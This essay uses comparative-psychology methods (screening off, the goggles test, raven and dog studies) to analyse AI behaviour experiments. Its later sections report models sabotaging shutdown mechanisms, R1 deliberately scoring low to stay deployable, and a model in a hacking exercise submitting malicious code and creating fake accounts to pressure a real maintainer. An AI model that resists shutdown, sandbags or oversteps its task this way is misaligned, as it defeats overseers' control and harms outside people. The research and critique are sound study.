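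Voudouris thinks this kind of simplicity should not count for or against a hypothesis once someone has proposed it. This view is compatible with Sober's account. Voudouris objects to ranking mental processes from simple to complex and then favouring the simple ones, and neither AIC nor the law of likelihood uses such a ranking.

The simplest explanation of the bedtime messages might be that Claude has a fixed chance of sending one in each reply, regardless of the time or the user. If that explanation is right, Claude should be as likely to say good night in its fifth reply as in its fiftieth, and as likely at 8:30 in the morning as at midnight.

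## Deriving a prediction from a hidden cause

If Claude has a fixed chance of sending a bedtime message in each reply, we can predict its behaviour without mentioning anything inside it. Somebody who finds this unsatisfying might add that Claude sometimes goes into a "caretaker mode", which produces the messages. Nobody has observed such a mode, but that isn't an objection in itself, since electrons were also proposed before anyone had observed them. We should ask what we would see only if the mode existed. The answer depends largely on how many different behaviours the mode is supposed to produce.

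### One behaviour

In his work on chimpanzees, Sober draws five diagrams of what might connect a stimulus S, which the researcher arranges, to one or more responses R. Each arrow means that one thing affects the next.

1. S → belief about another's behaviour → belief about another's mind → R
2. S → belief about another's behaviour → R
3. S → R
4. S → hidden cause, which affects both R₁ and R₂
5. S → R₁, and separately S → R₂

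Diagrams 1 to 3 are chains with two, one and no hidden steps. If we only record how often R follows S, we can't tell them apart. To see why, let S be a long conversation and R a bedtime message, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that Claude sends one in 50% of long conversations. If the caretaker mode is the only route from S to R, then

P(R | S) = P(mode | S) × P(R | mode) + P(no mode | S) × P(R | no mode)

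The mode might be present in half of long conversations, with a message 80% likely when it is present and 20% likely when it is absent. The overall chance of a message is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. The mode might instead be present in a quarter of long conversations, with a message 95% likely when it is present and 35% likely when it is absent, which also gives 50%. Or there might be no mode, and every long conversation has a 50% chance of a message. Collecting more conversations would make the 50% estimate more precise, but it would not show which of these explanations is right.

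Skinner argued that inner states can't alter the relationship between stimulus and response. His argument is about chains of this kind, and he was right about them. Researchers who can observe or change the middle of the chain have more evidence, but chatbot users usually can't do either.

### Two behaviours

Now suppose that the caretaker mode is also meant to explain why Claude reminds people to drink water. We keep the first set of numbers: the mode is present in half of long conversations, and it makes each behaviour 80% likely, against 20% without it. Each behaviour on its own still occurs in 50% of conversations. But the two now occur together more often than they would by chance:

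P(both) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

If a long conversation produced each behaviour separately, as in diagram 5, both would occur in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of conversations.

| What Claude mentions (invented numbers) | Shared hidden cause | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Both sleep and water | 34% | 25% |
| Only one of them | 32% | 50% |
| Neither | 34% | 25% |

The technical term for the difference is screening off. A screens off B from C when, once we know A, B gives no further information about C. In diagram 5, the stimulus screens off the two responses from each other. If we know that the conversation was long, learning that Claude mentioned sleep doesn't change the probability that it will mention water. In diagram 4, the remark about sleep is evidence that Claude is in the mode, even when we know the length. It raises the probability of the mode from 50% to 80%, and so the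 probability of a reminder about water from 50% to 68%.

With 1,000 conversations, we would expect Claude to mention both in about 340 if there is a shared cause and about 250 if there isn't. Chance variation is typically about 14 either way, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. With 20 conversations, we would expect about 7 and 5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The test can also miss a hidden cause. If every long conversation put Claude into the mode, each behaviour would occur in 80% of them and both in 64%, the same rates that would occur if the behaviours had separate causes. The test detects a hidden state only if that state varies while the stimulus stays the same.

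Checking whether the two remarks occur together can also suggest a hidden cause that doesn't exist. Claude's earlier replies are part of the text it reads, so a remark about sleep could prompt a later one about water. To prevent this, a researcher could make two copies of each conversation at the same point, then check the next reply in one copy for a remark about sleep and the next reply in the other for a remark about water. Neither copy would contain the other's reply, so one remark couldn't prompt the other.

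The biggest limitation is that any common cause with the same probabilities would also give 34%. Perhaps half of the users say they are tired, and Claude responds by talking about sleep and water. That explanation would fit the 34% as well as "caretaker mode" does.

If tiredness is the common cause, it should screen off the two behaviours from each other. Among tired users, Claude would show each behaviour in 80% of conversations and both in 64%, which is 0.8 × 0.8, so the association would disappear. It would also disappear among the other users, where both would occur in 4% of conversations. If the mode has nothing to do with tiredness, both should still occur in 34% of conversations in each group.

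Even if the figure did stay at 34%, we would only have ruled out tired users as the explanation. The word "caretaker" means more than "some common cause". It implies that Claude will also do other considerate things in the same conversations, such as shortening a task for somebody with a deadline. If the common cause is instead a batch of wellness articles in the training data, we might expect advice about posture and screen breaks but no extra help with the deadline. Anyone who uses the label needs to test a prediction that, like this one, depends on what the label means.

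### Counting the links

The psychologist Neal Miller used thirst in rats to make an older argument for hidden causes, that they can reduce the number of links an explanation needs. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. A thirsty rat presses a bar for water more often, drinks more, and tolerates more bitter quinine in its water. Linking each of the three inputs directly to each of the three outputs takes nine links. If all three inputs affect thirst, and thirst affects all three outputs, only six are needed. In general, *m* inputs and *n* outputs need *m* × *n* direct links but only *m* + *n* through a hidden state. With two inputs and two outputs, both arrangements need four links.

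In a commentary published with Heyes (1998), *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, the primatologist Andrew Whiten applied the same idea to animals that might understand minds. An ape might learn a separate rule for each combination of circumstance and action, such as that another ape who watched food being hidden will go and get it. Or it might group all those circumstances together as "she knows" and derive its predictions from that. Whiten called the benefit of this grouping "economy of representation". The ape has less to learn, but whether a scientist's theory also becomes simpler is a separate question.

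The number of links is also a poor guide to whether a hidden cause can be tested. Diagram 4 has three arrows and diagram 5 has two, so the hidden cause saves no links, yet the two diagrams make different predictions. If salt makes a rat thirstier than dry food does, salt should have the larger effect on bar-pressing, drinking and tolerance of quinine, whereas nine separate links would allow it to have the larger effect on drinking and the smaller one on bar-pressing. We could test this prediction about thirst with just two inputs and two outputs, where a hidden cause saves no links.

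Whiten concluded that researchers have to vary the outputs as well as the inputs. Otherwise an animal could pass with a couple of simple rules that lead to the same action. He praised an early false-belief experiment with children for doing this. The children had to understand that a character called Maxi could use his belief to deceive his sibling or to help his grandfather.

### Do chimpanzees read minds or behaviour?

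These arguments matter most in a long dispute about chimpanzees. The philosopher Robert Lurz, quoted on The Brains Blog, defines the two sides. The mind-reading hypothesis is that chimpanzees have concepts such as "see" and "belief" and use them to predict what others will do. The behaviour-reading hypothesis is that they have no such concepts and make these predictions from what they know about which behaviours go with which observable circumstances.

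The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The subordinates avoided food that the dominant could see or had seen somebody hide, and went for food that it hadn't seen. In one version, a dominant chimp watched the experimenter hide the food, but another dominant took its place before the competition began. The researchers reported that subordinates were more willing to approach the food in front of the newcomer than in front of a dominant that had watched. A natural interpretation is that the subordinates realised the newcomer didn't know where the food was.

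Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, object that a simpler thought would have been enough. The subordinate could expect the first dominant to go for the food because he was around when the experimenter hid it, and expect the newcomer not to because she wasn't. A chimp that thinks about what the first dominant knows also has to notice that he was there and facing the food, since it has no other way of finding out what he knows. A mind-reading chimp therefore has to do everything a behaviour-reading chimp does, and the behaviour-reading alone is enough to produce the right action. This objection is known as the logical problem.

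Povinelli and Vonk credit chimps with more than reflexes. They think chimps form abstract categories such as "threat display", which covers pursed lips and bristling hair, and use them to predict a charge or a blow. Both sides therefore accept hidden causes in the chimp's head, but disagree about whether any of them represent mental states. If none of them needs to, then by the razor of silence we should not assert that any does.

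On this view, more controls won't help, because each one gives the chimp another observable cue that could explain its behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk expect that "control will chase control with no end in sight".

The philosopher Marta Halina thinks that critics of this kind hold their own hypothesis to too low a standard. Her example, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), is a runner who weighs 50 kg before and after a marathon, on a scale that only registers changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that the runner didn't lose more than five kilograms. They also fit the claim that the runner didn't lose more than half a kilogram, but they aren't evidence for it, because the scale would have shown the same thing if it were false. Halina argues that the experiments could have counted against the mind-reading hypothesis in many different ways, while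 its critics can produce a behavioural rule to fit each result after it comes in.

This reply works well against rules that people invent afterwards, which have the same fault as invoking next-word prediction only after seeing the output. It works less well against the rule about Joe and Mary. A chimp could easily learn that rivals who weren't there when the food was hidden tend not to go for it, and anyone who proposed that rule in advance would have predicted the same result. By the law of likelihood, the result then favours neither side.

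### Tunnels and trapdoors

Sober's solution is to look at two behaviours together. In *Black box inference* (1998), he proposed a general procedure for testing a model with a hidden cause against a model without one, and he later worked out a version for chimpanzees. That version combines two experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues, in which chimps tried to steal food from a human competitor. In one, they mostly chose to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. In the other, they mostly chose a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one.

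A behaviour-reader might have learned separately that opaque things go with successful theft and that silence does too, as the two look and sound nothing alike. Sober would give each chimp both tasks in quick succession. If a chimp has one belief about what the competitor will notice, it should be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor if it chooses the opaque tunnel. The two choices should be independent, given the situation, if the chimp is instead following two unconnected rules.

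A correlation would be hard to detect in chimps that nearly always succeed. If they choose the opaque tunnel 95% of the time and the quiet trapdoor 95% of the time, they will do both about 90% of the time even if the choices are independent, and they can't do both more than 95% of the time, so the tasks would have to be harder. A correlation could also have a more ordinary explanation, such as a chimp being more alert on some days than others.

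In *Snipping or Editing?* (2016), the philosopher Kristin Andrews raises a deeper objection by asking why a behaviour-reader's rules should be unconnected. A chimp may have learned that it kept food when it was behind a rock and when it suppressed its usual food call, and it could group these as occasions when nobody detected it. Detection needn't be a mental concept, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimp that wants to avoid detection will choose both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor, so its choices will be correlated just as a mind-reader's would be.

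Andrews adds that a mind-reader has to learn from experience that seeing and hearing both lead to noticing, and that a behaviour-reader living in the same group would have the same experience to learn from. So if we assume the mind-reader can connect the two tasks, we need a reason to deny that the behaviour-reader can. If both can, the two hypotheses no longer make different predictions about screening off.

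This is the same problem as with the 34%. Sober's test can show that something connects the two choices, but not that the connection is a thought about minds. Showing a connection would still be progress, since it would rule out a chimp that only follows separate rules. But it wouldn't answer Povinelli and Vonk, who already credit chimps with more than separate rules.

Hayley Clatterbuck also thinks that Sober's approach fails to answer the logical problem. In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015), she suggests applying model selection, the family of methods that includes AIC, to the models in the chimp's head. Like a statistician, a chimp has to predict new cases from a limited number of old ones, so a mental model with too many adjustable parts could mislead it. If mind-reading lets it use a simpler model, it should predict better than it could by behaviour-reading,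 and that would have given our ancestors an advantage.

Clatterbuck derives a prediction about behaviour from Whiten's simplification. A chimp with one concept should cope sooner with a new kind of barrier than a chimp that has to learn a rule for each barrier. But a concept such as detection could simplify the model about as much, so we would still have to show that the simpler model is about minds.

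Andrews notes that in 2007 Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn conceded that an animal reads minds if it can treat behaviours that look different, but result from the same mental state, as instances of one abstract class. A chimp that uses "detection" to cover both sight and sound seems to come close. If both sides had to stop using the word "mind", some of their dispute might turn out to be about words.

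### The goggles test

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a kind of experiment that they thought could escape the logical problem. The animal learns something from its own experience that it couldn't have learned by watching others, and then has to apply it to someone else. Whiten calls this experience projection, which means using one's own experience of a situation to predict what another individual perceives or will do in it. This is a precise version of one meaning of "projection", attributing one's own state to others.

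The psychologist Cecilia Heyes worked out the best-known design, building on suggestions by others. It has three stages:

1. A chimp tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair is opaque and the other lets light through. Half of the chimps get opaque red goggles and half get opaque blue ones. The pairs must look the same from outside apart from the rims, and the chimp never sees anyone else wearing them.
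2. The chimp learns a game with four containers and two trainers. One trainer leaves the room while a third person hides food. Then both trainers point to a container, and the chimp gets a reward for following the one who stayed.
3. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay and put on goggles while the food is hidden. The chimp gets a reward either on all of these trials or on none, so it can't learn the answer from them.

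If the chimp understands that the opaque goggles stopped it from seeing, it should follow the trainer wearing the other pair. The trainers' posture, eyes and past behaviour don't indicate which one to trust, so the only useful information is what happened when the chimp wore the goggles itself. The colours are swapped for half of the chimps, so a liking for blue can't explain the result.

Povinelli and Vonk describe a version with buckets, in which a chimp finds that one colour leaves it in darkness and the other doesn't, then begs for food from people wearing the buckets. They say that in any such test the cue must be arbitrary, like the colour of a bucket, and the animal must never have seen how others behave with it. An earlier experiment by Povinelli's group, with ordinary buckets and blindfolds, didn't meet these conditions. The chimps showed no preference for begging from a person who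 could see them, but even if they had, they might have learned it from watching people with covered faces.

Heyes invited other researchers to find faults in the design. Thomas Zentall suggested that losing its sight in the opaque goggles might frighten a chimp, which would then avoid anyone wearing them. Heyes had partly anticipated this, and proposed using silvered screens if chimps couldn't get used to the goggles. Another remedy is to use two tasks, one where the chimp begs and one where it steals. A frightened chimp would avoid the person in opaque goggles in both tasks. A chimp that understands the goggles should avoid that person when begging but prefer them when stealing. Using two tasks also follows Whiten's advice to vary the outputs.

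Andrews doubts that even the goggles test would reveal mind-reading. A chimp that puts on opaque goggles learns that it bumps into things and can't get much done. It might expect others wearing them to be equally helpless, and so steal from them instead of begging, without thinking about sight. Penn and Povinelli reply that the chimp couldn't learn just from bumping into things that a person in goggles will fail to respond to begging. It would also have to realise that the goggles cause a general inability to tell what is going on, and that they would affect the person in the same way.

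Andrews's chimp uses its own experience of the goggles to predict what somebody else will do in them, so it is projecting whether it attributes to that person an inability to see or just an inability to act. Her objection is about which of these it attributes. A positive result could therefore support the label "experience projection" without settling whether "mind-reading" applies.

A negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one. As Whiten pointed out, there are several ways to understand other minds, and an animal that fails to project its own experience may be using a different one.

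### Infants, apes and birds

Researchers have since run versions of this test on several species. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier results. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks gave 18-month-old infants blindfolds that all looked opaque, but some could be seen through by the wearer. When an adult in a blindfold turned towards a toy, the infants who had worn the see-through kind followed the adult's gaze more than those who had worn the opaque kind.

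Chimpanzees gave mixed results in a study by Katja Karg and colleagues. The animals' experience with masks did not affect whether they followed a person's gaze. But when they could steal food, they preferred food under a lid that they knew was opaque from the experimenter's side.

A later study by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues is harder to explain in Andrews's way. Some great apes first learned that a barrier was opaque, and others learned that it was see-through from close up. They all then watched a video in which a man hid behind the barrier while somebody else moved an object. The apes who had learned it was opaque were more likely to look where a man with an outdated belief would search. An ape that only thinks people behind such barriers are helpless has no obvious reason to expect the man to search the object's old location.

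Ravens are good subjects because they hide food and steal from each other. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) used two adjoining rooms with windows that they could cover. When the windows were open and other ravens could watch, a raven hid its food more quickly and returned less often to improve the hiding place. It took its time when the windows were covered, though it could hear the other ravens.

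The researchers then taught each raven to look through a 2 cm wide peephole in one of the covers. The raven watched a person hide cheese in the next room and was then let in to find it. Nine of the ten ravens passed this training, and the tenth seemed scared of the peepholes. In the test, the windows were covered and one peephole was open. The next room was empty, but a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven. None of the ravens had seen another bird use the peephole.

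The ravens hid their food faster than they had with the windows covered and the peepholes closed (*P* = 0.012), and improved their hiding places less often (*P* = 0.024). The reported test statistic for speed is possible only if all nine birds changed in the same direction. Bugnyar and colleagues also report no significant difference between the peephole and the open windows, but the evidence for this is weaker. For speed, the *P* value was 0.08 after correcting for three comparisons and would have been about 0.03 without the correction, so the ravens may have behaved somewhat differently in the two situations.

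The ravens did worse on a subtler test. Somebody looking through a peephole can't see the area beside it along the same wall, so a raven that understood the view should have hidden food there. On average, the ravens made 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.297).

Emery and Clayton, two other specialists in bird behaviour, call the experiment a significant step forward in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* (2016), but they raise several problems. They say that the researchers chose the two measures after the fact, and that more typical ways of protecting food didn't differ between the conditions. The peepholes were low enough that a raven might have been able to see that the next room was empty. The birds may also have been reacting to the strangeness of hearing a raven they couldn't see.

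Bugnyar and colleagues replied to the last point that a nervous raven should have been cautious in general, but these birds still went back to look at their hiding places about as often as before. They only touched them less, and touching is what gives a hiding place away. That is a reasonable answer, but playing the same recording with both peepholes closed would have been a simpler check. The loudspeaker played only when a peephole was open, and the comparison with closed peepholes used live ravens, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the open peephole from the effect of the recording.

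The peephole also doesn't quite meet Povinelli and Vonk's conditions. The ravens had no experience of others using it, but a hole in a wall isn't an arbitrary cue, as the colour of a rim is. A bird that has lived among branches and fences may already have learned that rivals tend to find food when there is a gap between them and the food.

Emery and Clayton think they found experience projection earlier, in scrub jays. Their jays hid food either in private or in front of another bird, and three hours later got it back in private. The birds moved food that another jay had watched them hide, but only if they had stolen food in a previous experiment. This fits projection well, since the thieves had reason to expect theft from others. The thieves could also have learned simply that a bird can find food it didn't hide, but that alone wouldn't explain why they moved only the food another bird had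 seen them hide.

### Dogs

Dogs are good at reading human behaviour, so they might seem likely to pass. Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs in two experiments, using a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel that otherwise looked the same from outside. One tunnel contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. The dogs learned which was which by looking through the tunnels. During the tests, they could see the tunnels but not the screens.

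In the first experiment, the researchers first checked what the dogs remembered. A person hid behind the tunnels and made chopping noises with a knife and board, and 23 of the 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see through. The person then looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket on the dog's side. The dogs looked first in the direction of her gaze on 60% of trials, which was more than chance. But whether she looked through the transparent screen or the opaque one made no significant difference (*P* = 0.715). The data on how long the dogs looked at each side were about five times more probable if the screen made no difference than if it did.

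The chopping noises make this negative result more informative than most. The dogs knew which tunnel they could see through and used that knowledge for themselves, but either they didn't apply it to her or it didn't affect where they looked. She had put the buckets in place herself, so a dog might reasonably have thought she was looking towards a bucket she knew was there. The chimpanzees who later avoided an experimenter's view when stealing had also failed a gaze-following test.

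The second experiment therefore gave 60 other dogs a reason to care whether a person could see them. The person forbade them to take two pieces of food, one in front of each tunnel, and then either hid behind a curtain between the tunnels or left the room. A dog that projected its own experience should have started with the food behind the opaque screen when the person was hiding, and had no preference when she was gone. The dogs showed no preference in either condition, and her presence made no significant difference to which piece they took first (*P* = 0.773). They did hesitate for longer when she was in the room, so they hadn't forgotten about her.

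Lonardo and colleagues are cautious in their conclusions because the dogs had little to gain from choosing well. A dog faced no consequences for stealing the visible food and could usually eat both pieces. The curtain may also have made the person seem unable to intervene. They suggest repeating the experiments with the screens in plain view. If the dogs still ignored what the person could see, that would mean the tasks failed to motivate them, and the results would provide little evidence about projection.

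Povinelli and Vonk's conditions would be harder to meet in a test of whether Claude is projecting when it tells a user to rest, because a language model, unlike a dog, has been trained on many descriptions of how people behave when they are tired, blindfolded or behind a wall.

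## Testing rival explanations by changing the situation

A language model has a great advantage over a dog or a raven as an experimental subject, because the numbers in it stay fixed after training, so one trial doesn't affect the next. A raven that has looked through a peephole can't unlearn what it saw before its next trial. Researchers can give a model the same conversation a thousand times, then change one sentence and run it a thousand times more. If the replies differ by more than chance would allow, the change in that sentence caused the difference.

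The procedure has five steps:

1. List the rival explanations, and write down what each one predicts if a particular factor changes.
2. Pick a factor on which their predictions disagree.
3. Fix the predictions, the measure and the number of runs before looking at any results.
4. Change that factor alone.
5. Compare the rates, and count a failed prediction against the explanation that made it.

People are most tempted to skip the third step. Someone might predict that Claude will send fewer bedtime messages if the conversation states the time, and then find that it sends just as many. They could then say that Claude didn't take the stated time seriously. That could be true, but it is a new explanation and needs its own test.

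### Sums and a shutdown notice

The label "self-preservation" has been tested this way more than most. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. A model had to solve easy maths problems on a computer it controlled by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

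A drive to survive would explain why some models sabotage their own shutdown, but so would a drive to finish the problems they were given, since they can't finish once the computer is off. Schlatter and colleagues told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down", and three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Critics pointed out that the models now had two conflicting instructions. The researchers then tried four clearer prompts, which reduced the sabotage but often didn't end it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when the prompt told it to allow one "even if you have not completed the task".

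They also tested an explanation that came from the models. When asked afterwards, a model often reported that it had ignored the user's request to allow the shutdown because the developer's instructions, in the system prompt, took priority. If that was the reason, moving the request into the system prompt should have reduced the sabotage, but it increased.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model ran a command to get each problem, and a message with the third problem warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to run it again immediately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything else as non-compliance, including a quick look at the files, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. They ran each version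 of their experiment about 1,000 times.

| What the model read | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| An advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

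The last row is good evidence against a strong drive to survive. A model that valued its survival for its own sake would have as much reason to avoid a shutdown after the last problem as before it, while a model that only wanted to finish the problems would have no reason to avoid a shutdown at that point. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of about 500 runs each, both with the stricter instructions and when the shutdown came at the end.

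The results can't rule out a weak or rare drive. If the threat of being wiped made Gemini disobey in one run in ten, the chance of seeing no disobedience in 1,000 runs would be practically zero. But if it made Gemini disobey in one run in a thousand, the chance would be about 37%.

The step from 84% to 100% also involved two changes. The new instructions gave shutdown precedence and told the model to keep using the command. Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as a failure, so some of the improvement may have come from clearing up that misunderstanding. Testing each addition separately would show how much it contributed.

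Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the behaviour. When it tested Palisade's clearer prompts in its own set-up, they worked less well than the wording it had written itself. But one of Palisade's prompts said that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction", which is hardly ambiguous. If we call a prompt ambiguous whenever models disobey it, "instruction ambiguity" is only a label for disobedience. To treat ambiguity as a cause, we would have to measure clarity separately, perhaps by asking people who haven't seen the results which instruction should take priority.

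In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot repeated the comparison on o4-mini with Palisade's code. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's wording. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions all at once, so it can't show which change mattered.

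### Raising the stakes

Palisade also threatened the models, telling them that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again if it shut down. Sabotage rose substantially in every model tested, whereas Google DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model had no effect. The results are compatible because Google DeepMind added its threat to an instruction that had already produced full compliance, while Palisade's prompt left more room for a threat to change behaviour.

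| Explanation | Threat added to a weaker instruction | Threat added to a strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The model only wants to finish the problems | No change | No change |
| It has a strong drive to survive | More resistance | More resistance |
| It has a mild preference against shutdown, which strict instructions override | More resistance | No change |
| The threat makes the situation look like a story or a puzzle | More resistance | Probably no change |
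| **Result** | **More resistance** | **No change** |

Only the last two explanations fit both results. Schlatter and colleagues thought the models probably recognised the threat as fiction. Gemini's written reasoning gives some support to the puzzle explanation. Without an advance warning, 33% of its non-compliant runs included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, Gemini failed to comply much less often, but 89% of those failures included the same speculation. A member of the team compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and players assume the voice is part of the game.

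A better test would compare two equally dramatic threats. One group of runs would include Palisade's line about the only copy of the model. The other would include a statement that the computer holds the only copy of a family's photographs and that a shutdown will destroy them. If both threats increased resistance equally, we would have no reason to mention self-preservation, because an aversion to irreversible loss, or to dull endings in stories, would explain the result.

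The same comparison would help with a newer label, "peer preservation". Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found AI models acting to preserve one another. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human behaviour, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or show "something resembling AI solidarity". If a model protected a valuable database as readily as it protected another model, "solidarity" would add nothing to the explanation.

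A commenter on Palisade's post proposed another explanation, that these models behave as if they were still in training and an automatic grader were about to score their answers. To test this, the commenter rewrote the instructions as scoring rules that gave the model points for a shutdown once a notice appeared. Across four set-ups with 100 runs each, the models avoided shutdown once in total. With an added line much like Palisade's threat, the models avoided shutdown four times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

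This prediction was worth testing, but the commenter repeatedly adjusted the prompt while watching the results for o4-mini and codex-mini, and warned readers to discount those results. The result for o3, which avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs, doesn't have that problem. But Google DeepMind's instructions worked just as well without mentioning points, so the success of the scoring rules doesn't favour an imagined grader over clearer instructions as the explanation.

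One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, and that Gemini had followed this logic until a stronger instruction stopped it. On this view, a model doesn't need a permanent drive to survive, because it can work out in each conversation that staying on would help. Another commenter replied that when a goal comes from the prompt, developers can limit it there too. A third suggested giving a model its goal through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, with no competing task in the instructions. If the model still resisted shutdown, conflicting instructions couldn't be the cause.

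### Contrived tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* argues that research on "scheming" needs fewer anecdotes and more controls, and the first shutdown results fit that complaint. The 79% rate in one set-up sounded alarming, and researchers needed several controls to learn that most of it depended on the instructions.

Gerson and Aditya accept much of this criticism in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. They advise making the user's intent clear, avoiding hints towards the bad behaviour and keeping the situation realistic. They built more than 20 test situations and concluded in March 2026 that current models seldom misbehaved consistently unless the situation was somewhat contrived. They also re-examined the maths experiment in which a score above half would stop a model's deployment. DeepSeek's R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. In its reasoning, it often quoted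 a line in the prompt about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, and it had inferred that the user wanted a low score.

Gerson and Aditya removed that line and changed the document that contained the rule about scores. The rate fell to 4.2%, and in OpenAI's o3 it fell from 31.6% to zero. They attribute the original behaviour entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. But they had also made the document longer and moved the rule to a change log at the bottom, with a note that models were no longer meant to see it. The rate might therefore have fallen because a model that was trying to be deployed overlooked the rule or took it less seriously. A cleaner test would leave the rule where it was and add one sentence asking for the highest possible score.

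*Why Did My Model Do That?*, on investigating the causes of a model's misbehaviour, raises the same difficulty in general terms. It recommends careful changes to the prompt as by far the most effective way to verify a hypothesis, but raises the question of how researchers can know what a change alters. In one of its cases, R1 deceived people to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. In *Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper on the same problem, investigators therefore generate hypotheses about the cause before they decide whether bad behaviour reflects bad intent.

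In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives the critics a more ambitious reply. It acknowledges that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it, and that confusion often explains the behaviour as well as bad intent does. The institute built 11 test situations, chose 12 factors it could switch on and off, and ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models with the factors set at random. Several factors could differ between any two runs, but because the settings were random, the effects of the other factors average out when we compare all the runs that had a given factor with all those that didn't.

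Six of the factors should matter to an AI that pursues its own goals. They included whether humans were monitoring it and whether its goals conflicted with theirs. The other six, such as the date in the scenario and an explicit instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour, shouldn't change what such an AI stands to gain. Each group accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour. A conflict of goals multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%.

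UK AISI concludes that earlier examples were partly signs of genuine misalignment. The results show that incentives matter, which we would not expect if the models were only confused. They are weaker evidence that the models have goals of their own, because a conflict between an AI and its operators is also the plot of many stories, and a model continuing such a story would respond to the same factor. The even split between the two groups means little by itself, since the institute could have got a different split by choosing other factors.

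### "It thought this was a simulation"

In July 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to somebody else's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

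Nobody designed this situation to bring out bad behaviour, so the complaint about contrived tests is much weaker here. But the model referred to its targets as "personas", which suggested it thought they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute didn't yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

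If the model attacked because it thought this was a simulation, evidence that the maintainer is a real person should change that belief and so stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They let some copies of the model continue, with another program generating made-up responses so that nothing reached the internet. They asked other copies directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

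After about four pieces of extra information were added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, the copies that continued the task attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Adding an explicit prohibition to the summary stopped 22 of the 25 attacks, so Mythos 5 was evidently reading the summary rather than ignoring it. Yet the evidence about the maintainer had no visible effect on what the model did.

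This is strong evidence against the idea that the model misbehaved only because of an honest mistake, but it doesn't show what Mythos 5 believed while it was working. The model might have recognised the maintainer as real and carried on. It might never have considered whether the maintainer was real until somebody asked, as many of the attacking runs contained no reasoning about real-world harm. Or it might have gone on treating the maintainer as simulated despite the evidence. Asking the model about this in the middle of the task, then letting the same copy continue, would help narrow down the possibilities. If attacks became rarer, the model probably hadn't been considering the question on its own.

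The replay was also a simulation, and a model could correctly suspect this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it did so too often. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, while Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%. This makes it less likely that Mythos 5 had recognised the replay as a simulation, although a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down.

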